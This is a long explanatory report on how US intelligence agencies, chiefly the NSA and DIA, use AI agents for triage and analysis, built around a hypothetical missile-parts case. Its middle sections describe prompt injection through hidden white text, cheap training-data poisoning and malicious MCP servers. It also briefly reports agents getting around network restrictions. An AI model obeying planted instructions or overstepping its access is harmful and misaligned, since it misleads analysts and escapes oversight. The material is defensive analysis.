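An agent can search again when the first results raise a new question. In the pumps case, it might start with A, B and D. The mention of Tuesday would lead it to search the port registers, where it would find C. It would then look up "Mr. K." and find E, and a further search would show that Plant 12 and the institute are the same place. An analyst probably spends much of the time on such a case doing searches like these, which an agent could plausibly do in minutes instead of days.

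The agent's success depends on what it asks next. Asking "Who is Mr. K.?" leads it to E. If it asks "When did Karim Haddad last deliver to the institute?", it has already assumed that Mr. K. is Haddad, and the search will return more messages about Haddad. People make this mistake too. Developers can instruct an agent to look for evidence against its favored explanation before it writes, or give the same fragments to a second agent and ask for a different explanation. It is unclear how much the second agent would add, since debate between components seemed to contribute little to Tsegai and colleagues' security system.

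Empty searches can mislead an agent here, as they did with security alerts. A search for "Mr. K." could find nothing because the report's author wrote "Mister K," because a translator spelled the name differently, or because this analyst isn't cleared to read the report. An agent that records "no other Mr. K. found" is treating a failed search as evidence that no other Mr. K. exists.

Uncertainty can also get lost during a long investigation. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent that reads hundreds of passages has to condense its notes along the way. "Mr. K., possibly Karim" in the first set of notes can become "Karim (Mr. K.)" in the second. The final report then leaves out the doubt, and the analyst would have to go back through the log to discover it. Giving the model more text at once reduces the need for notes, but models tend to use very long inputs unevenly and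 can overlook a relevant passage in the middle.

### Errors that readers can and can't see

Invented facts are the best-known failing of language models. Analysts caught one invented fact in the 108 cases that Banstola and colleagues studied, but they may have missed others. Even counting only those that analysts would catch, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, because the sample is small. Analysts usually reused some of the agent's text, so an invented fact they missed would have had a good chance of ending up in the record.

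Small error rates add up over a long report. If each factual claim has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a report with 30 claims has only a 55% chance of containing no errors. Because most of the claims would be right, a reader who checks a few may stop before finding an error.

Readers can check a summary's claims by following its citations, though this may be slow, but they can't tell from the summary what it leaves out. A summary of A through D looks just as complete as one that includes E. This is the same problem as measuring recall in a ranking system, and the remedy is similar. Testers can take old cases, decide beforehand which documents a good summary must mention, and count how many the model includes. They should give extra weight to documents that overturn the obvious answer, since leaving out E does more harm than leaving out three messages about port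 fees.

A model's handling of conflicting sources needs separate tests. For example, the broker may write in an email that the freighter sailed on Wednesday, while the port register lists Tuesday. A model may report both dates, or choose one without mentioning the other. A model that usually relies on the newer source will often be right, but in the pumps case it would choose this year's email over the 2024 report. The NSA has not published results of any such tests on its own tools.

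### The standards for analysis

US intelligence agencies have written rules for what a finished analysis should contain. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress required evaluations of analysts' work in 2004 because of the September 11 attacks and an official estimate that had wrongly concluded that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned the mandate into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The version in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) does not mention AI, so its requirements presumably apply equally to a report that a model has drafted. ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its page on *IC Analytic Standards*.

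Under the first of the directive's nine standards for analysts' methods, a report should describe what affects the quality of its sources, such as their age, their access to the facts, their motives and the possibility of deception. A second directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, contains the detailed rules. The label "(D)" after a sentence meets only a small part of this requirement, because it shows where a claim came from but not how far to trust it.

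In the pumps case, A is a machine's transcript of a phone call, and the name in it could be wrong. The manager's company wrote B and could have falsified it. D is one person's account of what another promised. A model can report these weaknesses only if the software stored the necessary details with each passage. Directive 203 also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. Here, that summary should say that the whole link to the missile institute depends on the letter K.

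Analysts must also separate information from their own assumptions and judgments. The sale of twelve pumps to K. Haddad is information, at least if the invoice is genuine. Identifying K. Haddad as the Karim of the phone call is a reasonable judgment. Identifying him as Mr. K. too is an assumption. Under the directive, analysts should state such an assumption when an argument depends on it, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Language models write smooth paragraphs in which information, judgments and assumptions look alike. An agency could instead ask the model to fill in a form with separate fields for what the sources contain, what the model infers and what would change its conclusion.

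The directive gives two sets of terms for likelihood, both tied to the same percentages. Analysts must choose one set, and if they mix the two, they must add a note explaining that the terms mean the same thing.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
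| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence. An analyst might write, "It is unlikely that these pumps are going to the missile institute," and then explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the only evidence about Mr. K.'s identity is one report from 2024.

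A language model can easily learn to write such sentences, but it may write "unlikely" simply because intelligence reports often contain the word, not because the event has a 20% to 45% chance of happening. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested were about as confident when wrong as when right. Current models may well do better, and an agency can test one by comparing several hundred of its past judgments with what happened. If the model uses "likely" correctly, between 55% and 80% of the events it called likely should have happened.

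Confidence levels are harder to test because analysts don't use them consistently. The National Intelligence University reports that Directive 203 never defined the levels, so agencies and analysts have interpreted them differently. A model trained on their old reports would learn the same inconsistency.

AI can help analysts meet some of the standards. Reports should be timely and draw on all relevant information, and software can search far more of it than a person can. Reports should also explain how their conclusions differ from earlier ones, and a model can compare a draft with years of previous reports. Analysts must consider other explanations, which a model can produce in seconds, though a person still has to judge whether they are sound.

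To protect individuals, the directive also requires procedures to prevent and correct errors in personal information. If Karim Haddad is a farmer who ordered twelve irrigation pumps, an inaccurate summary could still put his name in a report on missile procurement. Later searches for his name would find that report, and an agent could cite it as a source.

### Tailored summaries and early agents

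The NSA has backed public research on summaries through the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which it founded with North Carolina State University. The laboratory hosts an eight-week summer program whose "grand challenge" is to generate a tailored daily report (TLDR) for each intelligence analyst. An analyst who follows the missile institute might get a page each morning summarizing the night's new messages, with links to related older reports.

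The hard part is deciding what to put on that page. A report built around the analyst's interest in pumps would leave out both a dealer in electronics and E. *Enhancing Intelligence Analysis*, a study with 22 decision-makers that the laboratory helped fund, points to a simpler improvement, linking similar reports so that readers can move between them. A link from D to E would have resolved most of the pumps case without any AI-written text. The researchers also wanted more work on what makes readers trust a report and on systems that detect signs that a report is untrustworthy.

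*SmartBook* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already gone further than daily summaries, using AI to help draft whole situation reports for intelligence analysts. Its team included a researcher from the Army Research Laboratory. The agencies were slower to adopt generative AI. The think-tank report *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (SCSP, 2024) found that managers had banned it, severely limited it or confined it to narrow uses such as summarizing documents. The report described their technical worries as well founded at the time.

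By August 2026, all 18 US intelligence agencies were using the CIA's Osiris, which summarizes large amounts of publicly available material, according to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026), a trade article promoting a conference. Summaries of public material are easier to check than summaries of intercepts, since an analyst can usually look up the original and compare it with other public accounts.

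The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence to the military, has been more open about agents than the NSA. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, described its plans at a conference in Tampa on 12 August. The DIA was partway through a 90-day "sprint" to build its first agency-wide AI platform. According to GovCIO Media, the platform was to include retrieval-augmented generation over internal information and a gateway for managing AI tools. It would also connect to some of the agency's older data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to databases and other tools.

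Kinney described preparations more than results. The DIA planned to try agents on its older data before giving them specific missions, according to *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026). This order makes sense because analysts already know the outcomes of many old cases and can check the agents against them. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* reported that Kinney thought the DIA might build agents within the next year, and that he said truly mature capabilities were in the "very early stages" across the federal government.

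Kinney expects agents to eventually work together across a combatant command, one of the military's major regional or functional headquarters, according to DefenseScoop (2026). He said that how agents should deal with one another is a question of "tradecraft," the intelligence term for professional method, and that it needed more work. The pumps case suggests why. If one agent guesses that Haddad is Mr. K. and three others repeat it, an analyst may think all four reached that conclusion independently.

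Another official, Aten, wants agencies to share agents but monitor them continuously, so that they can take one that behaves abnormally "off the shelf" and repair it. This should catch an agent that crashes or searches the wrong database, but it won't catch one that misses E, because that agent still behaves normally.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Evidence can be deliberately misleading as well as incomplete or confusing. Much of what the NSA collects comes from people who would like it to draw the wrong conclusion, and language models give them a new way to mislead it.

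A model receives its instructions and the documents it should read as one stream of text. Developers mark where the instructions end and train the model to treat the rest as material to read, but the model can still confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a document so that the model will mistake it for an instruction. The purchasing manager could add a line to every email, in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that the message is routine and needs no further attention. A human reader would see nothing unusual, but a model that followed the line would leave the email out of its summary.

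The injected text can also spread. If one agent copies the line into its notes, the next agent receives it from another agent rather than from a suspect. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance released on 20 May 2026, warns that malicious content can pass through a chain of agents in this way.

Security advice on prompt injection often focuses on theft, in which hidden text makes an agent send private data to the attacker. This is much harder on a classified network with no internet connection. Hidden text can still mislead an analyst without such a connection, since it only has to make the model leave one email out of a summary.

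The manager, for his part, can't see the NSA's system or learn whether the trick worked, though he could practice on public models that may resemble it. He also risks drawing attention to the message he wants to hide. An importer of irrigation pumps has no obvious reason to hide instructions to AI systems in his email, so if the NSA's software looks for such text, it could put the message at the top of the list.

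Software can guard against hidden instructions by stripping out invisible text or flagging phrases that read like commands, but an attacker can rephrase a command in countless ways. A stronger design limits what a successful injection can do. One model, with no access to tools, reads the suspect email and fills in a short form with the sender, date, goods and destination. A second model does the searching and sees only the form. The hidden instructions may still corrupt what the first model writes in the fields, but a field that accepts only a date leaves little room for new instructions. The drawback is that the second model never sees anything the form has no field for, including a joke or an odd phrase that might have exposed the manager.

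### Planted falsehoods and corrupted training data

A target can deceive a model without prompt injection. If the manager suspects that someone is listening, he can tell the broker that the pumps are for a farm. Intelligence agencies have dealt with such lies for as long as they have intercepted messages, and Directive 203 lists "possible denial and deception" among the things analysts should weigh about a source.

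Language models make it easier to fabricate documents in bulk. The manager's office could generate months of believable letters about wells, harvests and late deliveries. A search for the purpose of the pumps would then return twenty passages about farming, and the model might treat them as agreement among many sources, even though all twenty came from the same office. Good software would group passages by origin and count each origin once. In the pumps case, it would count the call and the invoice as one source, since both come from the manager.

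Adversaries can also tamper with the data that models learn from. *AI Data Security* describes two cheap methods. The first exploits large training collections that are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. When the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put something else there. Controlling enough sites to tamper effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. The second method uses Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles twice a month at known times. An attacker can insert false edits shortly before a copy is made, leaving volunteer editors too little time to remove them. By one estimate in the guidance, attackers could corrupt as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

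Several of the defenses rely on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. Whoever compiles a collection publishes a hash for each item. Developers recalculate the hash when they download an item, and discard the item if the codes differ. This lets them detect a page that someone has replaced since the hash was published, but not one that was already false when the compiler listed it. The guidance therefore also recommends a signed record of where data came from and who has changed it, which nobody can alter undetected.

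For pages collected from the web, where no trusted original exists, the agencies suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. This should stop a single vandal, but it is weaker protection against a government that controls hundreds of sites, which is the kind of opponent the NSA worries about. The agencies call the filtering of training data a "best-effort endeavor" and admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

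An intelligence agency that trains software on its own intercepts, as the NSA did with speech recognition, has an additional vulnerability because its targets supply some of the training examples. If analysts mark hundreds of the manager's farm letters as irrelevant and a classifier learns from those labels, it will give a low score to the next message about irrigation, even if that message is really about missile parts.

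Under the guidance's rule of thumb for spotting such attacks, a slow decline in a system's performance is probably due to drift, meaning that the world has changed since training, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule seems reasonable for criminals who want quick results, but a foreign intelligence service could add false examples over two years and cause a slow decline that looks like drift. Regular tests on a fixed set of old cases, kept apart from the training data, would at least show that something was wrong.

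### Connecting models to tools

The DIA adopted MCP about three months after the NSA published its warnings about the protocol. Anthropic, the AI company, popularized MCP in November 2024, and the NSA now calls it the de facto standard. MCP works like an adapter between a language model and its tools. The model writes a request, a client program puts it into a common format, and a server program passes it to the right tool and returns the result. At the DIA, one such tool might search an old database of reports that nobody wants to rebuild.

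According to the NSA, MCP's rapid spread "has outpaced the development of its security model." The protocol doesn't require servers to check who is asking or what that person may see. This is a serious gap for the DIA, whose analysts don't all have the same clearances. A server that logged in to the old database through one account with full access could return reports to people not cleared to see them, unless the developers added their own checks.

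A user's approval of a server also gives limited protection, because in many systems the operator can later change what the server does without asking again. In one demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers connected a malicious server to the same AI client as a trusted WhatsApp tool. The server presented harmless instructions when the user installed it, then switched to malicious ones after its second use and induced the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user. In another case, tools with blanket access to a user's accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, could copy private material into public view.

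The agency's main advice is that developers should treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have already vetted the tool. They should group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, run their own local servers for private data and filter outgoing connections. Each tool should have only the access it needs and run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong. The NSA also wants detailed logs of every tool use, including who made the request and its exact wording.

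In the pumps case, these measures would stop a hidden line in the manager's email from making the agent delete files or read another analyst's cases. The logs would be useful even without an attack, because an analyst could see that the agent had never searched for "Mr. K." But access limits can't stop the agent from treating as true an email it is allowed to read. For that, the guidance relies on filters that look for hidden instructions between steps, and it acknowledges that security products built for the purpose are few and immature.

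An agent can also cause trouble without an adversary. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued advice on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users did not intend, such as getting around network restrictions or moving sensitive data. An agent that is told to find out who Mr. K. is, and is refused access to E, might look for another way to get access.

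## How much time is saved after checking

An analyst who receives an agent's report on Mr. K. still has to check whether it is right, so the time the agent takes is a poor guide to how much sooner the State Department gets its answer. Defense One paraphrased Imbordino as saying that AI will shrink work that takes days or weeks, but the claim came without figures for how long the AI takes to run or how long its work takes to check. Simple arithmetic shows what a large reduction would require, and trials in other professions give some idea of whether those requirements are met.

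### The cost of checking

Suppose an analyst needs 16 hours to identify Mr. K. and write up the evidence. An agent does it in half an hour, and the analyst then spends four hours checking the result. One result in five is so poor that the analyst starts again by hand. The average time is:

**Time with AI = running time + checking time + (share of results redone × time to redo them)**

That is 0.5 + 4 + (0.2 × 16), or 7.7 hours. The agent alone is 32 times as fast as the analyst, but with checking and repairs the work goes only about twice as fast.

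| Case | Running | Checking | Redoing | Total hours | Speed compared with 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 2.1 times |
| The AI is instant | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 times |
| Nothing needs redoing | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.6 times |
| Checking takes half an hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 times |
| Checking takes as long as the task | 0.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 19.7 | 0.8 times (slower) |

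Making findings quicker to check saves much more time than making the model faster, which barely helps. How long checking takes depends on what the agent found. The analyst can confirm the freighter's sailing date in the port register within a minute. But if the agent reports that nobody else goes by "Mr. K.," the analyst can confirm it only by repeating the search, and a report built on such findings could take as long to check as to write.

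The share of results that people redo also limits the speedup. If they redo a fifth of them, the work can go at most five times as fast, even if the AI is instant and checking takes no time. Turning two weeks of work (80 hours) into half a day would be a 20-fold speedup, so people could redo at most one result in 20, and redoing that many would take the whole half day, leaving no time for checking.

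Careless checking looks like an improvement to a manager who considers only the hours. If the analyst notices only 70% of the faulty reports, fewer are redone and the average falls from 7.7 hours to 6.7, but six in every hundred reports go out wrong.

"Days or weeks" may also include waiting. The 16 hours of work could take ten working days because the analyst spends eight of them waiting for a linguist to translate a call. Machine translation could remove most of that wait without reducing the 16 hours of work. The largest savings may come from shortening such waits, although the analyst would still wait for some of that time if the linguist had to check the key sentence.

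OpenAI has measured most of the terms in the formula for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred its version to a human's only 39% of the time. If the experts had redone the other tasks from scratch, they would have worked 1.12 times as fast as without AI, or 1.39 times as fast if they had instead kept asking the model for new versions. An older model, GPT-4o, would have slowed them down.

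*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of claims about time saved, reports that OpenAI's announcement advertised models as "roughly 100x faster" than experts. That figure leaves out the time spent reviewing the models' output. Rajiv Gupta's "100x" may leave it out too.

The 1.12 figure is probably too low, since a version can lose to an expert's and still be usable. When other experts rated the work on which GPT-5 had lost, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic." If the experts had redone only that share, they would have worked about 2.2 times as fast, close to the result for Mr. K. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-5. But Lijo calculates that even if nobody had to redo anything, the work could go at most about 3.6 times as fast, because review alone takes 27% of the original time. Better models would raise that limit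 only if their work were quicker to review.

### Speed and accuracy in trials

Good trials with intelligence analysts are hard to find. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for investigators who work largely with public sources, found no paper in its collection that tested whether AI support made decisions faster or more accurate. Apart from the trials with security alerts, the closest evidence comes from other people who read, reason and write for a living. Lijo collected several of the best-known trials:

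| People and task | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants, tasks that suited the model | 25% less | 30–34% higher scores |
| Consultants, a task chosen because the model did it badly | 18–30% less | 60–71% correct instead of 84.5% |
| People doing writing tasks | 40% less | 18% higher grades |
| Physicians reasoning about cases | About two minutes more per case | 6.5% higher scores |
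| Experienced programmers | 19% more | Slightly more repairs afterwards (possibly chance) |

The consultants are the most instructive case because the task the model did badly looked like ordinary consulting work. Those who used GPT-4 finished it 7 to 12 minutes sooner but gave 14 to 25 more wrong answers per hundred. Lijo calculates from this that the AI was worth using on this task only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in under about 48 minutes. Undoing a report that wrongly names Karim Haddad as a missile supplier could take far longer, and people might never notice the mistake.

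An analyst may not know in advance whether a task suits a model. Summarizing 30 messages about port fees probably does, and deciding whether two men are the same person may not, but the analyst starts both by typing a request.

People are also poor judges of the time they save. The 16 programmers in the table worked on 246 real tasks in a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. In a follow-up in late 2025, returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, which suggests that better tools had helped, but there were only nine of them and METR warned that they might not be typical. If the NSA asked its analysts whether AI saves them time, their answers would be weak evidence.

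Two other studies tested tasks closer to combining scattered information. In an experiment in *LEVA* (2024), people explored data through interactive charts, and a language model cut the time they needed to write the final report by 42% on average. In one case, the model's summary didn't make clear who the key player was, which is the question an analyst would need to answer in the pumps case.

In the second study, *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), scientists wrote an assessment of climate change research with an AI assistant. It is the only study here that involved anything like weeks of work. Participants estimated that a comparable task without AI would have taken between 100 and over 200 person-hours. They had used the tool, so their estimates deserve some of the same doubt as the programmers' guesses. The scientists added most of the final content themselves, and none of them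 fully trusted the AI.

Even careful checking doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), 106 people answered difficult questions, saw a language model's answer and then did their own research. They got 73% to 74% right. Ten other people, who used only web search, got 73% right. The second group was very small, but these results give no sign that the model's answers made people more accurate than web search alone.

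### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that the bias can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious mistakes. Its examples include accidents with Tesla's Autopilot and with Army and Navy air defense systems.

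Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment in a national security setting, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten seconds or less for each. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right.

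People who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after seeing its advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Switching was not always a mistake, since half the advice was correct. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand the technology. If the same pattern holds for analysts, a short introduction to AI could make them more trusting before experience makes them more careful.

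People who were better at the task also switched their answers less often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong. This is a drawback for an agency that wants AI to help with languages or subjects its analysts don't know well, because those analysts are probably the most likely to defer to its advice.

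Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count the rounds with correct advice.

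The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Those can't all be real rejections, because only about half the advice was correct and people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count probably includes people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

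It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They learn about AI and military decisions at West Point, and Kahn and colleagues think this training helped but can't prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today.

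The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This difference suggests a simple remedy. An agency could tell its analysts how often a tool is wrong on the kind of task they are doing, if it has measured this.

Giving reviewers the wrong error rate could do real damage. Lijo had one AI model check financial briefs drafted by another, and 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewing model was given the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Also telling it to treat the drafter's record as unverified did not help much. People may behave differently, but an agency might well use AI reviewers of this kind.

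Better tools can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has found nothing wrong in 200 summaries has little reason to read the 201st closely. Other researchers they cite favor designs that push people to verify an answer independently, and warn that some explanations can increase misplaced trust. In the pumps case, the software could show the analyst the engineer's email and prompt them to suggest who Mr. K. might be before revealing the agent's answer. This extra step would reduce the time saved.

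### A human to "double-, triple-check"

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check." The rest of the sentence, as DiMolfetta quoted it, is about making sure the agency is "in complete compliance with the law." Kosiba didn't say that people would check whether the AI is right. That is a separate check from legality, because an analyst could search for Mr. K. lawfully and still get the wrong man.

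A panel at an intelligence conference that month said human judgment remains critical for compliance and for validating what machines produce, according to INSA (2026), an industry association. David Cattler, a former head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, also favored keeping a human in the loop and warned that speed does not necessarily mean success, according to AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*.

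At high volume, whether the promise is feasible depends on what counts as an output. In the missile inquiry, the software classifies 10 million messages and passes 2,855 to the analyst. If every classification counts, checking each one three times, at one minute per check, would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. The agency has just lost thousands of staff and is unlikely to spare that many. If only the 2,855 messages count, checking each three times would take 143 hours, which is feasible. But those checks would miss the 145 relevant messages that the software wrongly discarded.

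Three checks also catch fewer errors when the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If each check misses 30% of errors and the checks are independent, only 2.7% of errors survive all three. But if all three reviewers read the same English translation of the manager's call, none of them will discover that the recognizer transcribed "Karim" as "cream." A third reviewer who knows that two colleagues have approved a report may also read it less carefully. An agency would do better to have one reviewer listen to the recording, another check the report against its sources and a third search for what the agent left out.

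Some errors are hard to see even with unlimited time. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the NSA, asked 32 US intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. The analysts were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 30-minute lesson on the usual flaws in AI images raised this by about 9 percentage points, though the true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 15. Much of the improvement came from recognizing real photographs as real. The lesson was worth the half hour, but the trained analysts still misjudged about one image in five.

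An agency that can't check everything has to choose what to check. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people made less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people, along with its prediction. This depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy, which it hardly did in the small models that Yu and colleagues tested.

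The agency could also skip some checks if audits showed that errors were rare enough. Lijo uses the rule of three to estimate that about 300 audited outputs without an error would support an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 a rate below 0.1%. The results apply only to the kind of task audited, so 3,000 good summaries of shipping emails would be little evidence of how well the model summarizes phone calls. A new version of the model would presumably need new audits.

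### Reading what nobody would have read

The comparison so far has been with an analyst who does the same work by hand, but for much of what the NSA collects, no analyst does that work. In his one direct quotation about triage, Imbordino says AI could let the agency "triage so much more," which is a claim about quantity. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, NSA language tools covering more than 90 languages already let analysts sort millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant few.

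The best argument for the NSA's plan is that the software would find relevant messages the agency would otherwise miss, which the formula for time saved doesn't measure. Reading all 10 million messages in the missile inquiry would take about 167,000 hours, and reading the 2,855 that the software picks out takes 48. That is a 3,500-fold speedup, but nobody would ever have spent the 167,000 hours. If a keyword search would have found 500 of the 1,000 relevant messages anyway, and the software finds 855, including those 500, then the AI has added 355 messages, which might include the report about Khalil.

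*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) provides some evidence that AI widens what people cover. It estimates that in early 2024, after a group of financial analysts gained access to an AI platform from the data company FactSet, their reports drew on about two more text sources and discussed nearly three more topics about each company. These analysts had differed little from others for most of 2023, before they gained access. More sources don't necessarily make a report more accurate, however, and they also need checking.

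Lt. Col. Mark Bailey, whom AFCEA quotes, imagines an AI system in 2000 that linked Mohamed Atta's repeated entries into the United States with his suspicious contacts abroad. The system "might not have provided certainty," Bailey wrote, but it could have led someone to look more closely at the man who became the lead hijacker of September 11. The example is persuasive partly because we now know who Atta was. A system in 2000 would also have flagged many innocent travelers with odd contacts, and Bailey lists false positives as a risk.

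How serious the AI's omissions are depends on what analysts would have read without it. If nobody would have read the 145 messages that the software discarded, the agency is no worse off for missing them. But if analysts stop running their own keyword searches because they rely on the AI, some of the 145 may be messages they would have found. Neither aircraft experiment can show how likely people are to relax in this way, because all the participants first gave their own answer, so the researchers could not measure errors of omission.

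An AI tool that covers more material can also give analysts more work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested how well language models choose articles about cyber threats that deserve an analyst's attention. The models often found over 90% of the relevant articles, but typically fewer than 40% of their picks were relevant, which the researchers warn may add to analysts' workload. If an NSA tool did the same with a source nobody had been reading, analysts would gain new leads but have to throw out more than six items for every four they kept.

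## How the NSA adopted AI and where its models come from

When Imbordino spoke in September 2026, some NSA analysts had been using generative AI, which writes text or makes images, for about three years. Officials have discussed this in speeches and testimony, but they have rarely given figures and haven't named the models. Private companies build the strongest models, so what analysts can use depends on contracts and computer chips as well as on what the agency wants.

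### From a roadmap to "all the models"

In September 2023 Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told the same Billington summit that the agency had just finished a "roadmap" for AI. The roadmap explored how the agency would use generative AI in its missions and how this might affect its workers, according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says*. Nakasone gave little further detail, but he said that the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission" and that he looked at it differently for cybersecurity. So the agency probably had longer experience with AI in intelligence than in cybersecurity, although the 2026 remarks came from its head of cybersecurity.

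The only figures came from Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, who said in July 2024 that more than 7,000 analysts had begun using generative AI tools in the past year, according to Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says*. That is a lot for an agency with about 39,000 civilian and military employees, a number that Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* cites from a 2024 document on a Maryland government site. But the tools were pilots, and Haugh said people used them for "business workflows" as well as for intelligence and cybersecurity, so the count might include people who used a chatbot only once, for a minor office task. Haugh also called the feedback "overwhelmingly positive," but users can misjudge such tools, as METR's programmers did.

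Haugh said the NSA had more than 170 AI projects, including about ten that "we gotta get right." The rest were for people to experiment with, though some might become just as important. He didn't name the ten, so we can't tell whether triage was one of them.

Later statements are more ambitious but less specific. In *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, written testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2026, Rudd (2026) called the development of AI tools "a constant, not an exception" and wrote that the NSA was investing in AI to deliver "insights and outcomes" faster. He also credited the agency with a critical role in recent combat operations, but didn't mention AI there. In May, Darren Turner, the agency's executive director, said the NSA was still trying to understand how it could use the various models, according to The Record.

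By 27 August the deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted "access to all the models." DiMolfetta reported Kosiba as saying that the NSA had used AI for decades and that what had changed was "what these models can actually do." This may explain why an agency with 7,000 users in 2024 was still working out what to do with AI two years later. Models had gone from summarizing documents in 2024 to running long searches by 2026, and the agency had to rethink which jobs to give them.

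The closest public support for Imbordino's idea is a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The article reports that AI has helped spy agencies sift large amounts of intelligence and is particularly valuable for finding overlooked intercepts. It gives no examples or figures and doesn't specify which agency found the intercepts.

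### Where the model runs

Kosiba didn't explain what "access" meant. DiMolfetta points out that the NSA could use a model through the company's own service, run a version inside a government network, or receive a model only to test the security of classified systems. The agency could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's help.

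If the analyst on the missile-parts inquiry pastes the institute engineer's email into a company's online service and asks who "Mr. K." is, the text travels over the internet to the company's data center to be processed. Even if the company deletes it at once, the analyst has sent a secret outside the classified network and revealed that the NSA reads the engineer's mail. The service is convenient for public material because new versions arrive there first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal customers in August 2026, about a month after its public release, through a service that had passed the government's security review for cloud products.

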